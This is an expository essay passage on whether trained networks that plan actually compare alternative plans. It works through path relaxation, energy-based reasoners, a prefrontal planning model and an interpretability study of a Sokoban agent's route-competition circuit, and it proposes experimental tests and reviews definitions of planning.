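*Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) also divides reinforcement learning methods by how they infer actions. An amortised method maps the situation directly to a distribution over actions, while an iterative one optimises that distribution afresh each time. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) suggests that model-free reinforcement learning corresponds to amortised inference and model-based reinforcement learning to iterative inference. The Sokoban agent fits this scheme poorly, since its training is model-free but it refines its plan over many iterations before moving.

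### A path relaxing between fixed ends

A path with two adjustable points shows how one plan can improve without being compared with another. The ends are fixed at 0 and 3, and the waypoints between them, p and r, both start at 0. Each step moves one waypoint to the mean of its neighbours, beginning with r. The energy in the table is the sum of the squared gaps, p² + (r - p)² + (3 - r)².

| Waypoint moved | (p, r) | Energy |
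|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 9 |
| r | (0, 1.5) | 4.5 |
| p | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.375 |
| r | (0.75, 1.875) | 3.094 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 3 |

Every move improves the path, which approaches even spacing. The rule is also a form of gradient descent. The slope of the energy with respect to r is 4r - 2p - 6. At the start the slope is -6, and subtracting a quarter of it from r moves r to 1.5.

The relaxation passes the usual tests. More iterations give a better path, and the same rule works with 50 waypoints, though it needs more iterations. The state can be read directly as a plan. If an experimenter holds p at 2, r settles at 2.5 instead of 2. If the experimenter moves p once and then releases it, the path returns to (1, 2), as expected of a path-independent system.

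This path has only one sensible solution, but adding an obstacle can create a choice. Suppose the waypoints stay at distances 1 and 2 along the way but can move sideways, and both ends of the path are at sideways position 0. A rectangular obstacle fills the space between the waypoints, from -1 to 2 in the sideways direction. Each waypoint again moves to the mean of its neighbours, but it stops if it would enter the obstacle.

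If both waypoints start at 3, they come to rest at 2, along the upper edge, and the path is 5.47 long. If they start at -3, they come to rest at -1, along the lower edge, and the path is 3.83 long. The starting guess determines the side, so a path that starts above stays there even though the lower route is shorter. Shifting the obstacle so that it runs from -2 to 1 makes the upper route shorter, but each start still leads to the same side as before, so this relaxation fails the swap test.

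An experimenter can steer the path to the other side of the obstacle by moving both waypoints across it. If the experimenter moves only one, the path stops changing with a waypoint on each edge of the obstacle. This path isn't a valid plan because it cuts through the obstacle.

### Policies with more than one optimum

Marino, Piché and their co-workers applied the learned update to simulated robots that hop, walk and run. In situation s, the network repeatedly improves the mean and spread of a Gaussian over actions:

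μ(t+1) = f(s, μ(t), ∇A(t))

The agent refines its policy this way five times before each move, then draws an action from it. A separate network estimates the long-term value of an action and supplies the gradient. On the robot tasks, the iterative agent matched or outperformed an agent that computed its policy in one pass.

The experiments also show the obstacle problem in a trained system. Marino and colleagues ran the optimiser ten times in each of 100 states per agent and measured how far apart the resulting means were. On all four main tasks, separate runs ended at different optima in some states. The plots show the states with the largest differences, so they do not show how common this is. Each run still ends with a single peak, and the agent acts on that peak.

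Reaching different optima helps during training because the agent tries a wider range of actions. A one-pass policy that could represent several peaks closed the performance gap on the hopper and walker tasks, but not on a third, so better optimisation seems to explain part of the advantage too.

The agent improves its plan over time, but its behaviour fails the test of extra computation. Five more iterations at test time raised the estimated value of its actions, but the robots performed about the same, and slightly worse on two tasks. Marino and colleagues suggest that the extra iterations exploit errors in the value estimates. A system can therefore fail this test even if it has a plan that it refines.

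In another experiment, the researchers replaced the value estimates with ones computed by looking ahead with a model of the environment. Without retraining, the optimiser matched the performance of an agent trained with the new estimates. So the agent's actions depend on how it evaluates them, which the Sokoban steering experiments could not establish. But new estimates change the slope at the current action as well as the scores of distant actions, so the result doesn't show that the agent compares separate actions.

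### Descending a learned energy

Instead of learning the update, a network can learn the energy and let gradient descent provide the update. Du, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization*, trained a network to assign an energy E(x, y) to any proposed answer y for problem x. Starting from random numbers, the answer then follows

y(t+1) = y(t) - η ∇E(x, y(t))

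until the energy stops changing. Training used only five steps, so longer runs could have spoiled the answer. To prevent this, Du and colleagues sometimes started from the results of earlier runs, much as Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss starts from partly finished mazes. This reduced the error on one task from 0.0491 to 0.0287.

That task was to find the shortest distance between every pair of nodes in a graph. The networks trained on graphs with up to ten nodes, and the table gives their mean squared errors.

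| Network | Same size | 15 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| One pass | 0.1233 | 1.4089 |
| Recurrent | 0.1259 | 0.1083 |
| Energy minimisation | 0.0274 | 0.0464 |

Du and colleagues report that energy minimisation also generalised to graphs with 30 nodes, while the recurrent network did not. The method therefore passes the tests of extra computation and larger problems. But its accuracy, like that of Georgiev and colleagues' Bellman-Ford network, suggests that it compares routes somewhere. The descent refines a single table of distances, so the comparison probably happens inside the network that computes the energy.

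Du and colleagues argue that an energy is easier to learn than a solver, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. In their example, a logic puzzle, the energy is the number of broken rules, which is quick to compute. They acknowledge that finding an answer that breaks no rules may still take an enormous number of steps. They also list as a limitation that gradient descent works poorly when answers must be discrete, such as true or false. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Diffusion* (2024) tries to make the descent easier by using a sequence of energy functions instead of one.

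The model in *Energy-Based Reasoners* applies the same idea to an internal state, adding a little noise at each step, and a readout decodes the answer from that state. With 1.8 million parameters, it solved 99.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and 87.4% of Maze-Hard in single runs. When the researchers replaced the gradient step with a directly learned update, accuracy on Sudoku fell from 98.96% to 60.05%. Some of that drop may come from training settings chosen for the energy version, but following a gradient clearly helped.

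Within a run, only the slope of the energy affects the next state. The program compares options only when it selects among finished runs, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments with many starts. It returns the answer with the lowest energy, which raised Sudoku accuracy to 99.9% with five runs. Adding 10 to the energy of every state near one answer would barely change the runs there, but it would probably stop the program from selecting that answer.

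The difference is easy to see in problems with many solutions, such as the N-Queens puzzle, where the model has to complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. On 8x8 boards with five to seven queens missing, every run gave a valid answer, and 20 runs per board found 98.1% of the distinct solutions on average. The landscape contains many good answers, and each run settles on one without comparing it with the others.

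### Robot plans rewritten until they stop changing

A plan can also be a piece of text. Li, Sun and Mu (2025), in *Closed-loop Long-horizon Robotic Planning via Equilibrium Sequence Modeling*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write instructions for household robots. The model receives a task and its previous draft, x(t), and writes a new one:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), c)

Here c is the context, which can include feedback on earlier attempts. The first draft is empty, and the process stops when the model returns a draft unchanged. Each training example pairs one of these final drafts with the correct plan, so the model learns to improve drafts at which it would otherwise stop. The gradient uses the same shortcut as HRM's.

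Li and colleagues put this process inside a second loop. The inner loop rewrites the plan without acting. The outer loop then tries the plan in the environment, or in a learned simulation of it, and adds the result to the context. A failed attempt therefore changes the problem the inner loop has to solve, and the inner loop starts again from the old plan.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that planners completed in a household simulator when they could not correct their plans. Tree-Planner samples many plans (25 for the figures here), merges them into a tree of actions and chooses among the branches.

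| Method | New scene and task | New scene | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 24.19 | 41.05 | 26.07 |
| Tree-Planner | 38.71 | 51.58 | 40.38 |
| Rewriting one plan | 40.32 | 65.26 | 41.88 |

The percentages in the first column are consistent with a set of 62 tasks. If there were 62, rewriting beat Tree-Planner by one task. Its lead was larger in new scenes. Refining one draft did at least as well as choosing among many in these tests, so good plans are weak evidence that a system has compared alternatives.

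However, the evidence that Li and colleagues' model doesn't compare alternatives is weaker. The model keeps one written draft, but a language model scores many possible words at each position, and those words may name different actions. It might also weigh several plans in its activations before writing one down. The text between iterations doesn't show whether it compares alternatives in either way.

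### The spacetime attractor

In *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex*, Kris Jensen and colleagues propose that the prefrontal cortex plans by settling on a whole trajectory. They describe a network called a spacetime attractor, in which each neuron represents a location and a delay. For example, the neuron for location x at delay 3 is active when the agent expects to be at x after three moves.

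The connections contain a map of the environment. Neurons excite each other if an agent could move between their places from one delay to the next. Neurons for different places at the same delay inhibit each other. The agent's current location drives the neurons for delay 0, and expected rewards drive those for later delays. Activity is diffuse at first, then settles on a path through space and time. The agent moves to the place active at delay 1, and the rest of the plan shifts forward by one step.

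This looks like the refinement of one plan except in its early stages. When two separate routes led to the goal, the activity for both competed until only one remained. If the routes were equally good, it could be either one. If one route was shorter, the network reliably settled on it from a diffuse start, but stayed with the longer route when it started close to that one.

The eight-cell maze shows why path length matters. From a, the goal b can support x at delay 1 through a two-move path, but can support c only through a four-move path. The neurons for x and c suppress each other, so the better-supported move wins. This winner-take-all circuit compares options in parallel, so the theory's planner doesn't need serial search. The starting state can override the comparison, as in the two-attractor rule whose boundary depended on the scores.

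Jensen and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on tasks in which rewards changed over time. In the hardest task, each place had a separate random reward at each moment, and the agent sometimes had to give up an immediate reward for a later one. They report that the trained networks developed the same kind of representation, dynamics and connections as the handmade network.

The journal eLife published the unrevised preprint with two reviews, which raise several objections:

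- **Whether it is an attractor.** The networks ran for few time steps compared with the response time of their neurons, and the reviewers wanted evidence that a trajectory persists without sustained input.
- **What the reward inputs contain.** The network receives rewards already sorted by place and time. One reviewer suspects that these inputs provide most of the plan.
- **Scale.** The examples involve short horizons and limited branching.
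- **Whether training found the same solution.** Trained networks often develop signals that track progress through a trial. These networks also had connections between distant delays that the handmade network lacked, and responded differently when the experimenters disturbed less valuable trajectories.

The objection about persistence matters less for planning than for the brain theory. In the handmade network, removing the reward input makes the activity diffuse again, but any network with input injection depends on its input in this way. The objection about rewards is only partly convincing. In the eight-cell maze, a reward at b isn't enough to determine whether to go through x or c, so the network still has to combine the reward with the map. But the theory needs to explain where timed rewards come from.

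The doubts about the trained networks are more serious here. If training reliably produced the handmade circuit, that would be good evidence that ordinary training leads to competition between plans. But the differences that appeared when the networks were disturbed involve less valuable trajectories, where the effects of comparing plans should be visible.

### Does a gradient compare neighbouring plans?

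The strongest reply to these counterexamples is that a gradient already ranks alternatives. At the start of the relaxation, the slope of -6 means that a slightly larger r would be better and a slightly smaller one worse, so increasing r might count as choosing between two neighbouring plans.

The relaxation, however, never evaluates two plans. It calculates the slope from the current p and r with the formula 4r - 2p - 6, without computing the energy at r = 0.1 or r = -0.1. A derivative is defined as the limit of such comparisons, but a system can calculate it without making any. An observer could use the slope to rank the neighbours, just as they could measure which of two attractors is closer.

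Counting every derivative as a comparison would also exclude almost nothing. The halving rule is gradient descent on ½(x - 1)² with a step size of 1/2, so it would count as choosing between neighbouring numbers. One could accept this and say that comparison comes in degrees, but the tests would then detect comparison in nearly any system that settles by descending an energy, including systems with no actions.

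Even if small changes count as options, a slope gives no information about a distant alternative. Suppose every path that passes below the obstacle receives a penalty of 10. The upper route is now much better, and a system that compared the two routes would switch to it. But a small change to a lower path doesn't change the penalty, so the slope is the same as before and the path stays where it is.

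Whether a gradient method compares plans also depends on whether its slope is taken over a state that describes a single plan or one that spreads its weight over several. In the two-route example of planning as inference, the state was the probability of each route, and the slope contained the difference between the routes' scores. A toll on one route would therefore change the slope directly.

### Estimating the gradient by sampling

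Some systems can't calculate the slope, so they estimate it by trying nearby plans. With p at 0, the energy is 8.42 at r = 0.1 and 9.62 at r = -0.1. Dividing the difference in energy by the distance between the two points gives -6, the same slope the formula gives. A system that uses this method has evaluated two plans, and swapping their scores would move r in the wrong direction.

If the system keeps the better of the two plans, it clearly meets the definition. The case is less clear if it uses the estimated slope to jump to r = 1.5, because it then adopts neither plan. It still compares two scores to decide whether to increase or decrease r, so it compares options if those directions count as options. Either way, it compares only nearby plans. If both samples lay on the same side of the obstacle, both scores would include the toll, which would cancel out in the comparison.

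Sampling alone doesn't create a comparison, however. Marino and colleagues' optimiser draws sample actions, finds the slope of the estimated value at each one, and averages the slopes. Adding 5 to the score of one sample, without changing its slope, would have no effect on the update. Other estimators weight each sample by its score. Suppose that one sample lies a distance d above the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ², another lies d below it, and their scores are Q₁ and Q₂. The estimated slope is then

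d(Q₁ - Q₂)/(2σ²)

Here the difference between the scores determines the direction, and swapping them reverses it.

Samples can also be far enough apart to represent different plans. In a comparison of optimisers, Marino and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method, which scored 100 sampled actions, kept the best ten and fitted a new Gaussian to them. If the samples covered both sides of an obstacle, the method could discard the actions on one side and keep those on the other, although its final action might not be one it had scored. The cross-entropy method needed more than ten times as many iterations as the learned optimiser to perform comparably well.

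## How to detect a comparison of options inside a network

If a trained network compares options, its weights implement the comparison. The Sokoban agent is the best example so far of what this looks like. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked inside the agent for several candidate plans, found none, and concluded with low confidence that it does not search. A year later, four of the same researchers traced the circuit that builds the plan and reached a different conclusion.

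### How the agent builds a route

The agent has three layers with 32 channels each. Each channel has one number, its activation, for every square of the board. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, inspected all 96 channels by hand and labelled 59 of them as path channels. Twenty of these represent box movements in a single direction, so a high activation at a square in a "box down" channel means the agent will push a box down from that square. Ten do the same for the agent's own movements, and the other 29 combine directions.

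Each square stores only its own directions, so a route is a chain of squares, each pointing to the next. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover moves 10 to 50. This lets the network store two pushes through the same square, one now and one later.

The network starts short route segments at the boxes, the targets and the agent. Extension kernels, small grids of weights that let each square affect its neighbours, then lengthen these segments. Some kernels continue a segment in a straight line and others add a turn. Routes grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet.

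Walls produce negative activation, and the same kernels carry it back along the route, erasing the steps that led to the wall. In one 20x20 level, a route growing backwards from the target reaches a junction where it can go straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so it goes straight, turns later, and runs into a wall. Negative activation then travels back to the junction and weakens the straight direction, so the route turns there instead and leads to a solution. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network drew its route through the wall.

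They repeated this intervention in 512 levels, at places where part of a plan had lost over half its activation just after a neighbouring square turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for the long-term channels and 48.9% for the short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to other sources of negative activation in the short-term channels, including competition between directions.

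Bush and colleagues' examples of revised plans do not show whether the agent scores two plans or repairs a fault in one. These explanations are hard to distinguish in this circuit. The wall exposes a fault, which lowers the activation of one direction, but the alternative takes over because its activation is now higher.

### Two equally good routes

To see how the network chooses, Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes are visible in the activations by the second iteration, with similar strength at the box's square. The network extends both for a few iterations. At the sixth, the signal for "down" is stronger at the box's square and the signal for "right" fades.

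The circuit responsible is a winner-take-all mechanism. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another, and each strengthens itself. A simplified form of the network's equations shows how suppression can work:

h ≈ o · tanh(μ + i · j)

Here h is a channel's activation at a square, μ is a constant, i is the new content arriving from elsewhere, and o scales the output. The gate j lies between 0 and 1. In one case the researchers traced, a strong "right" channel pushed the gate of a "down" channel towards 0, which blocked the content that would have activated the "down" channel.

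Taufeeque and colleagues then set the weights between the "box down" and "box right" channels to zero, and both routes stayed active. This is the most direct evidence that competition between the routes normally removes one of them.

This result doesn't show that the better route wins, because the two routes were equally good. "Down" won because its channel strengthens itself slightly more than the "right" channel does.

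### What the winning activation measures

Another experiment gives some idea of why the network chooses one route over another. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with two routes from a box to its target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, and started the network from a state in which both routes were already partly encoded.

| Squares left to draw, long route | Squares left to draw, short route | Winner |
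|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Long |
| 3 | 2 | Short |

The competition therefore depends on when each route reaches the target and how strong its activation is, not on length itself. The network usually selects short routes because its kernels extend a route by about one square per operation, so a short route tends to connect first. In the first row, however, both routes reached the target, and the network selected the longer one because it arrived with a higher activation. Taufeeque and colleagues' summary, that the agent picks whichever route reaches the target first, leaves out this effect of activation strength.

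This still meets the definition of a comparison of options, because two routes each have an activation and the relation between the activations determines which route survives. The definition requires an evaluation, but the evaluation can be poor. A race without suppression would be different, because the first route to finish could end the process before the other received a score.

The finding may also explain why the 2024 probes for future reward revealed no separate values for separate plans. If the path channels do not encode length, they would not contain the step costs that such a probe was meant to detect. Taufeeque and colleagues now suspect that the network computes its overall estimate by counting active squares.

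Suppression also helps explain the two cases in which Bush and colleagues opened a shorter route and the agent ignored it. Once a route is complete, its strong activations suppress any alternatives, so a new route has to develop despite that suppression.

The known comparison is between directions for a single box. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network evaluates each box separately, but they cannot explain what determines when it switches between boxes. Sokoban levels are often hard because of the order in which the boxes must be moved, and in the 2024 example this order improved with thinking time. It is unknown whether the network compares whole plans that move the boxes in different orders.

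### Ablations, interventions and later versions

Two sets of measurements support the labels on the channels. The first tests which channels carry the plan from one move to the next. The researchers replaced the stored activations in a group of channels with those the network would have produced if it had started from a blank state and seen only the previous picture of the board. This removes the group's long-term memory but keeps its short-term computations.

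Removing the memory of all 59 path channels lowered the solve rate on medium levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Removing the memory of random sets of 37 path channels, to match the size of the smaller group, still lowered it by 41.3%. So the network stores its plan mostly in the path channels. These results don't show whether the network compares routes, because a solver that built and stored a single route would also solve fewer levels without its memory.

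In the second set, the researchers changed activations at 10,000 moments of play to make the agent take a different action.

| What they changed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Channels for the next action, spread across the board | 99.7 |
| Channels for the next action, at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Box and agent path channels | 88.1 |
| Box path channels | 86.3 |
| Agent path channels | 53.2 |
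| Earlier probe for box movement | 82.5 |
| Earlier probe for agent movement | 20.7 |

The figure for the agent's path is low partly because those channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the researchers did not filter out the moments when it was. These results show that the activations control behaviour, but not that the network compares one activation with another, since any network that follows its plan would change its action if a different plan were forced on it.

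The researchers' claims about value became more cautious over time. The 2025 abstract describes the activations as analogous to a value function, a rule that assigns a value to each situation or action, and says their magnitudes determine which branch of a plan survives. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2026), the version published at a machine learning conference, no longer mentions a value function in its abstract and calls the algorithm "planning-like". The researchers' conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, use the phrase "sort of a value function". In the later text, they still argue for the resemblance but also describe the differences, chiefly that the activations don't reflect the penalty for each step.

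The later text nevertheless makes a bolder claim about the agent as a whole, presenting it as a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The slides define search as considering many plans and picking the best according to some criterion. The winner-take-all circuit fits this definition for the routes of one box if "best" means the most strongly activated.

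The circuit does not seem to be specific to one training run. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more copies of the agent, trained from different random starting weights. All had path channels and extension kernels, and most had the pattern of self-strengthening and mutual suppression, although the suppression was weak in some.

In the original agent, this pattern appeared after about 19 million of the two billion training steps. The researchers tracked it with the measure

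(s - r) / (|s| + |r|)

where s is the average weight from a direction to itself and r is the average weight from one direction to another. The measure reaches 1 as soon as s is positive and r is negative, however small they are, so it dates the pattern and not an effective competition. The weights themselves kept growing for the rest of training. Nobody has reported when zeroing them first begins to leave two routes in the plan.

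### Settling and comparing in the same process

In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque and colleagues describe a plan's effective value as "the result of an equilibrium rather than a variable assignment". An ordinary search program calculates and stores a score for each route, then compares the scores. In the Sokoban agent, activation spreads along each route while rival directions suppress one another, and a route's value is the level at which its activations settle. The agent may never hold two finished scores at the same time.

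A circuit with two units shows how settling can carry out a comparison. In the eight-cell maze with the link f-b open, let X be the activity of a unit for "go to x" and C the activity of one for "go to c". Let u and v be the support for each move, and w the strength of suppression. Both units update together:

X(t+1) = max(0, u - wC(t))

C(t+1) = max(0, v - wX(t))

With w = 1, u = 0.8 and v = 0.3, and both units starting at 0, the pair (X, C) goes through (0.8, 0.3) and (0.5, 0) to (0.8, 0), where it stays. Swapping u and v makes it end at (0, 0.8). Whenever the two supports differ, the only fixed point has the better-supported unit active and the other at 0, and the circuit reaches it from every starting state. The circuit is therefore path-independent, and its only function is to compare two options.

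An experimenter could look for the effects of suppression strength, w, on the circuit's behaviour. With w = 0, the circuit settles at (0.8, 0.3) and both options survive, as both routes did when Taufeeque and colleagues zeroed the weights between them. With w = 2, an option that has already won can stay active even when the other is better. If v is 0.6 and C has already won, X stays at 0 until u exceeds 1.2, so the circuit keeps C, the worse option, when u is 0.8.

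Comparison also takes longer when the options are close. With w = 1, the circuit needs three updates to settle when the supports are 0.8 and 0.3, but seven when they are 0.8 and 0.6. A solver that settles without comparing options might slow down on longer routes, but there is no obvious reason it would slow down when a second route becomes nearly as good as the first.

### A test with two feasible routes

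The Sokoban results suggest a four-part test for other networks. The full test is a proposal, but Taufeeque and colleagues have carried out parts of it on their agent, mostly in single levels.

#### Vary the relative cost

The first part gives the network two complete routes and changes how good one is relative to the other. In the eight-cell maze with f-b open, the routes from a to b take 2 moves through x and 4 through c. An experimenter would lengthen the route through x in stages. On a square grid, a detour adds an even number of moves, so this route could take 2, 4 and then 6. A solver that compares lengths should choose x at 2 moves, favor neither route at 4, and choose c at 6.

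The experimenter should test many levels at each difference in length between the two routes, and plot how often the network takes the upper route against that difference. Including rotated and mirrored copies of each level would cancel out a preference for a particular direction. If the network compares something other than length, it may switch routes at a point other than where the lengths are equal, as the Sokoban agent probably would on routes with many turns. This graded test is a proposal, and the two-route levels that Bush and colleagues built for their steering experiments would be a convenient starting point.

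#### Look for the rejected route before the choice

If the network compares routes, some trace of the rejected route should be present before the network rejects it. In the Sokoban level with equal routes, this means looking for the trace between the second and sixth iterations, because it may be gone by the end.

This step requires finding two routes and a number attached to the losing route that behaves like an evaluation. The number should fall when that route gets worse and nothing else changes, and it should help predict which route wins. Taufeeque and colleagues have shown that both routes are present with similar activations. Measuring how the losing route's activation changes as that route gets worse is a proposed experiment.

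Bush and colleagues' probes assign each square only the label with the highest score. If "down" narrowly beats "right", the decoded plan shows a single "down" arrow, with no sign that "right" scored almost as high. An experimenter looking for a comparison should therefore keep the scores for all the labels.

#### Change one value and predict the switch

The third part is the most informative. Suppose x scores 0.8 and c scores 0.3, and consider two solvers. One takes the option with the higher score. The other takes x if x scores at least 0.5, and otherwise takes c without using c's score.

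| Change | Takes the higher score | Checks x against 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | x | x |
| Raise c to 0.9 | c | x |
| Lower x to 0.4 | x | c |

Both solvers switch if x's score falls to 0.1. Most steering experiments, including Bush and colleagues', resemble this case because they heavily suppress the chosen route. To tell the solvers apart, an experimenter has to raise the losing score without changing the winning one, or lower the winning score by less than the gap between them.

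A proposed test for the Sokoban agent is to add gradually larger amounts to the losing direction at the box's square during the iterations before the choice. The choice should flip when the addition exceeds the gap between the two activations, adjusted for the bias that breaks ties. Adding the same amount to both directions, or adding it at a square on neither route, should have little effect. The addition has to continue until the network has chosen, because a network with one resting state can undo a brief addition.

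The experiment with the half-drawn routes comes closest to changing a value alone. Leaving one more square of the long route undrawn flipped the choice, although neither route changed length. But it also changed how much of the route existed. An activation in this network encodes both whether a step is present and how strong it is, so changing the value always changes the plan somewhat. Small changes that keep both routes in place are probably the best available substitute.

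#### Disable the competition

Finally, the experimenter removes the connections that seem to make the routes compete. If those connections carry out the comparison, the network should then keep both routes. DT-Net keeps both routes of a loop even when no connections are removed, so this test is informative only in a network that normally returns one route.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran this test on a level with equal routes. A proposed version with unequal routes would be more convincing, because the worse route would have to survive despite its lower activation. Two proposed controls would also help. The first removes the same number of other connections, which should not let both routes survive. The second checks that the damaged network still solves levels with only one route. Without these controls, the second route might survive because of general damage to the network.

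The experimenter should look at the activations as well as the agent's behaviour. The agent must act, so its final layers will pick a move even if the plan contains two routes. If removing the competition leaves both routes in the plan but hardly affects which one the agent follows, the final layers are probably doing some of the comparing.

### How the test can mislead

A probe may find a value that the network never uses. For example, a network trained on many mazes could record the length of every corridor because the lengths help with some other prediction, but not use them when it picks a route. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that earlier probes for the agent's plan had a milder version of this problem, because they gave weight to channels that were merely correlated with the plan as well as to the path channels. Intervening on the path channels worked far better than using the probe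 for the agent's movements. For box movements, the difference was within the margin of error, so the argument is weaker for the box-movement probes.

Experimenters can also make the opposite mistake. If they expect a value to represent length or reward, they may miss one that represents something else, as may have happened in 2024.

A learned preference can also look like a comparison of options. The Sokoban agent favours straight lines because its straight kernels are stronger than its turning ones, and in an open room a straight line is often a good route. Taufeeque and colleagues also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, sometimes changes which plan the agent picks, in ways unrelated to which plan is better. If the network always picks the same route in a test level, a fixed preference explains the result as well as a comparison does.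 Varying the route length while keeping the number of turns constant would distinguish the two explanations, as would putting the shorter route on the side that the network disfavours.

A network may suppress a move to postpone it rather than reject it. When two boxes will pass through the same square at different times, the first push suppresses the second in the short-term channels. After the agent has made the first push, the suppression ends and the long-term channel passes the second push back to the short-term one. Both pushes belong to the same plan, but an experimenter who saw one direction suppress the other could mistake this scheduling for a choice between options. In a real choice, the rejected direction should not return after the agent makes the chosen move, unless something in the level has changed.

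A test can also miss a comparison that is spread across channels, layers and iterations. The Sokoban agent has between three and six box channels for each direction, its three layers each hold a version of the plan, and the activations change at every iteration. Editing one channel in one layer may have no effect because the other channels and layers restore it. A solver that examined routes one after another would be even harder to detect. A negative result is stronger evidence against a comparison if the experimenter has edited whole groups of channels and recorded activations throughout the run.

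Some networks may also fail the test on levels of a size at which they should pass. In the Sokoban agent, activation decays as a route grows, and on a 40x40 level the plan fades after 10 to 15 squares. The agent might then reject a distant route only because its plan for that route was incomplete. Multiplying the weights that update the state by 1.2 let the agent solve zig-zag levels up to 25x25 instead of 15x15. A factor of 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop on the 40x40 level, while the other activations changed chaotically. Two-route levels should therefore be small enough for the network to complete either route when it is the only one.

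### The cases and the tests

The table below shows the results of the tests for the systems covered so far. "Measured" means researchers ran the test on a system of that kind, and "derived" means the result follows from the system's rule, usually in a worked example. The column for feasible routes shows whether the system returns one of two complete routes and favours the better one. The last column shows whether it computes a value for the option it rejects and uses that value in choosing.

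Some entries need a word of explanation:

- **Dead-end filler.** The measured entries come from DT-Net, which does not match the rule exactly, and the derived ones from the hand-written rule. The work in *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends* included no interventions on the activations, so the entry for steering is derived.
- **Equilibrium model.** This row covers the path-independent maze networks. The test of a changed goal is the one in which Anil and colleagues started a network on one maze from its final state on another.
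- **Recursive reasoner.** With one start, HRM's resting state can depend on where it begins, but that is a cruder form of steering than editing a plan. TRM returned valid alternatives among equally short routes, which doesn't show how it responds to unequal ones. With many starts, ordinary code chooses among the finished answers by residual or by vote and not by the length of the route.
- **One-plan refinement.** The entries describe the path that relaxes around an obstacle. Trained systems of this type vary, and Marino and colleagues' simulated robots did not perform better with more iterations.
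- **Sokoban agent.** Bush and colleagues changed walls during episodes, which alters the routes but not the goal. The last entry rests on a few specially built levels, and nobody has reported changing the rejected value alone.

| System | Extra computation helps | Larger inputs | Readable plan | Steering | Changed goal | Choice between feasible routes | Value of the rejected option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
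| Dead-end filler | Yes, measured | Yes, measured | Yes, measured | Yes, derived | Yes, measured | No, measured | None, derived |
| Path-independent equilibrium model | Yes, measured | Yes, measured | Yes, measured | If sustained, derived | Yes, measured | Not reliably, measured | Unknown |
| Recursive reasoner, one start | Yes, measured | Unknown | Yes, measured | By starting state, measured | Unknown | Unknown for unequal routes | Unknown |
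| Recursive reasoner, many starts | Yes, measured | Unknown | Yes, measured | Unknown | Unknown | By residual or vote, derived | Yes, derived |
| Value iteration | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | If sustained, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived |
| Linear value propagation | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | If sustained, derived | Yes, derived | Usually, derived | Yes, derived |
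| One-plan refinement | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | Yes, derived | No, the start decides, derived | None, derived |
| Sokoban agent | Yes, measured | Up to a limit, measured | Yes, measured | Yes, measured | Unknown | Usually, measured | Yes, measured |

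## Whether planning requires comparing options

The dead-end filler and the path that relaxes around an obstacle both pass most of the usual tests for planning without comparing two options. This counts against the tests if planning requires comparison, but the fields that study planning define it differently.

### Definitions that require alternatives

Some definitions of planning explicitly require comparing options. Principia Cybernetica Web's cybernetics dictionary includes two in its entry *Planning*. In Arbib's, the planner generates courses of action, compares them and chooses one before acting. In Krippendorff's, the planner decides among descriptions of alternative courses of action. In cognitive science, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as simulating the consequences of possible courses of action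 and selecting "the one that maximizes expected value". The definition that Bush and colleagues took from Hamrick and colleagues also requires comparison, because it includes the word "best".

A ball in a bowl shows why someone might require planning to involve comparing options. The ball comes to rest at the bottom from many starting points, gets closer the longer it rolls, and goes elsewhere if someone tilts the bowl. It therefore passes rough versions of several tests for planning, but nobody says that it plans. If someone digs a deeper hollow beyond a ridge, the ball stays where it is. A better alternative has no effect on it, so requiring a comparison excludes it for a principled reason.

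One objection is that the requirement is too strict. An agent that makes N decisions with K options each has K^N sequences to consider, so ten decisions with four options give over a million. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which people dealt with this by dropping unpromising branches, in a task where the best route sometimes began with a large loss. A definition that took "maximizes" literally would exclude human beings, since nobody compares every sequence. A definition that requires at least two evaluated options avoids this problem.

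*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) is often quoted in this debate, but its definition of an optimizer differs slightly from a requirement to compare options. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an explicitly represented objective. A program that examines plans one by one and stops at the first with a score above 0.5 arguably fits, although it never compares one score with another. The definition is also stricter in one way, since a system can compare options without an explicit objective. The paper uses a bottle cap to distinguish an optimizer from its products. The cap holds water in because a person searched for a tool that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything.

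### What neuroscientists mean by planning

*Planning in the brain* (Mattar and Lengyel, 2022) defines planning as selecting an action, or a sequence of actions, "in terms of the desirability of their outcomes". "Selecting" suggests several candidates, but the definition does not explicitly require a comparison. An agent could also find one action's outcome desirable and take that action.

Mattar and Lengyel review the evidence and find that, across species and tasks, the brain represents future states in a way consistent with planning that is "focused, depth-limited, and serial". This doesn't settle whether planning requires comparing options, because a serial planner could remember the score of one route while it examines another, or it could stop at the first acceptable route. They say that the available data are not enough to answer more detailed questions about the algorithm.

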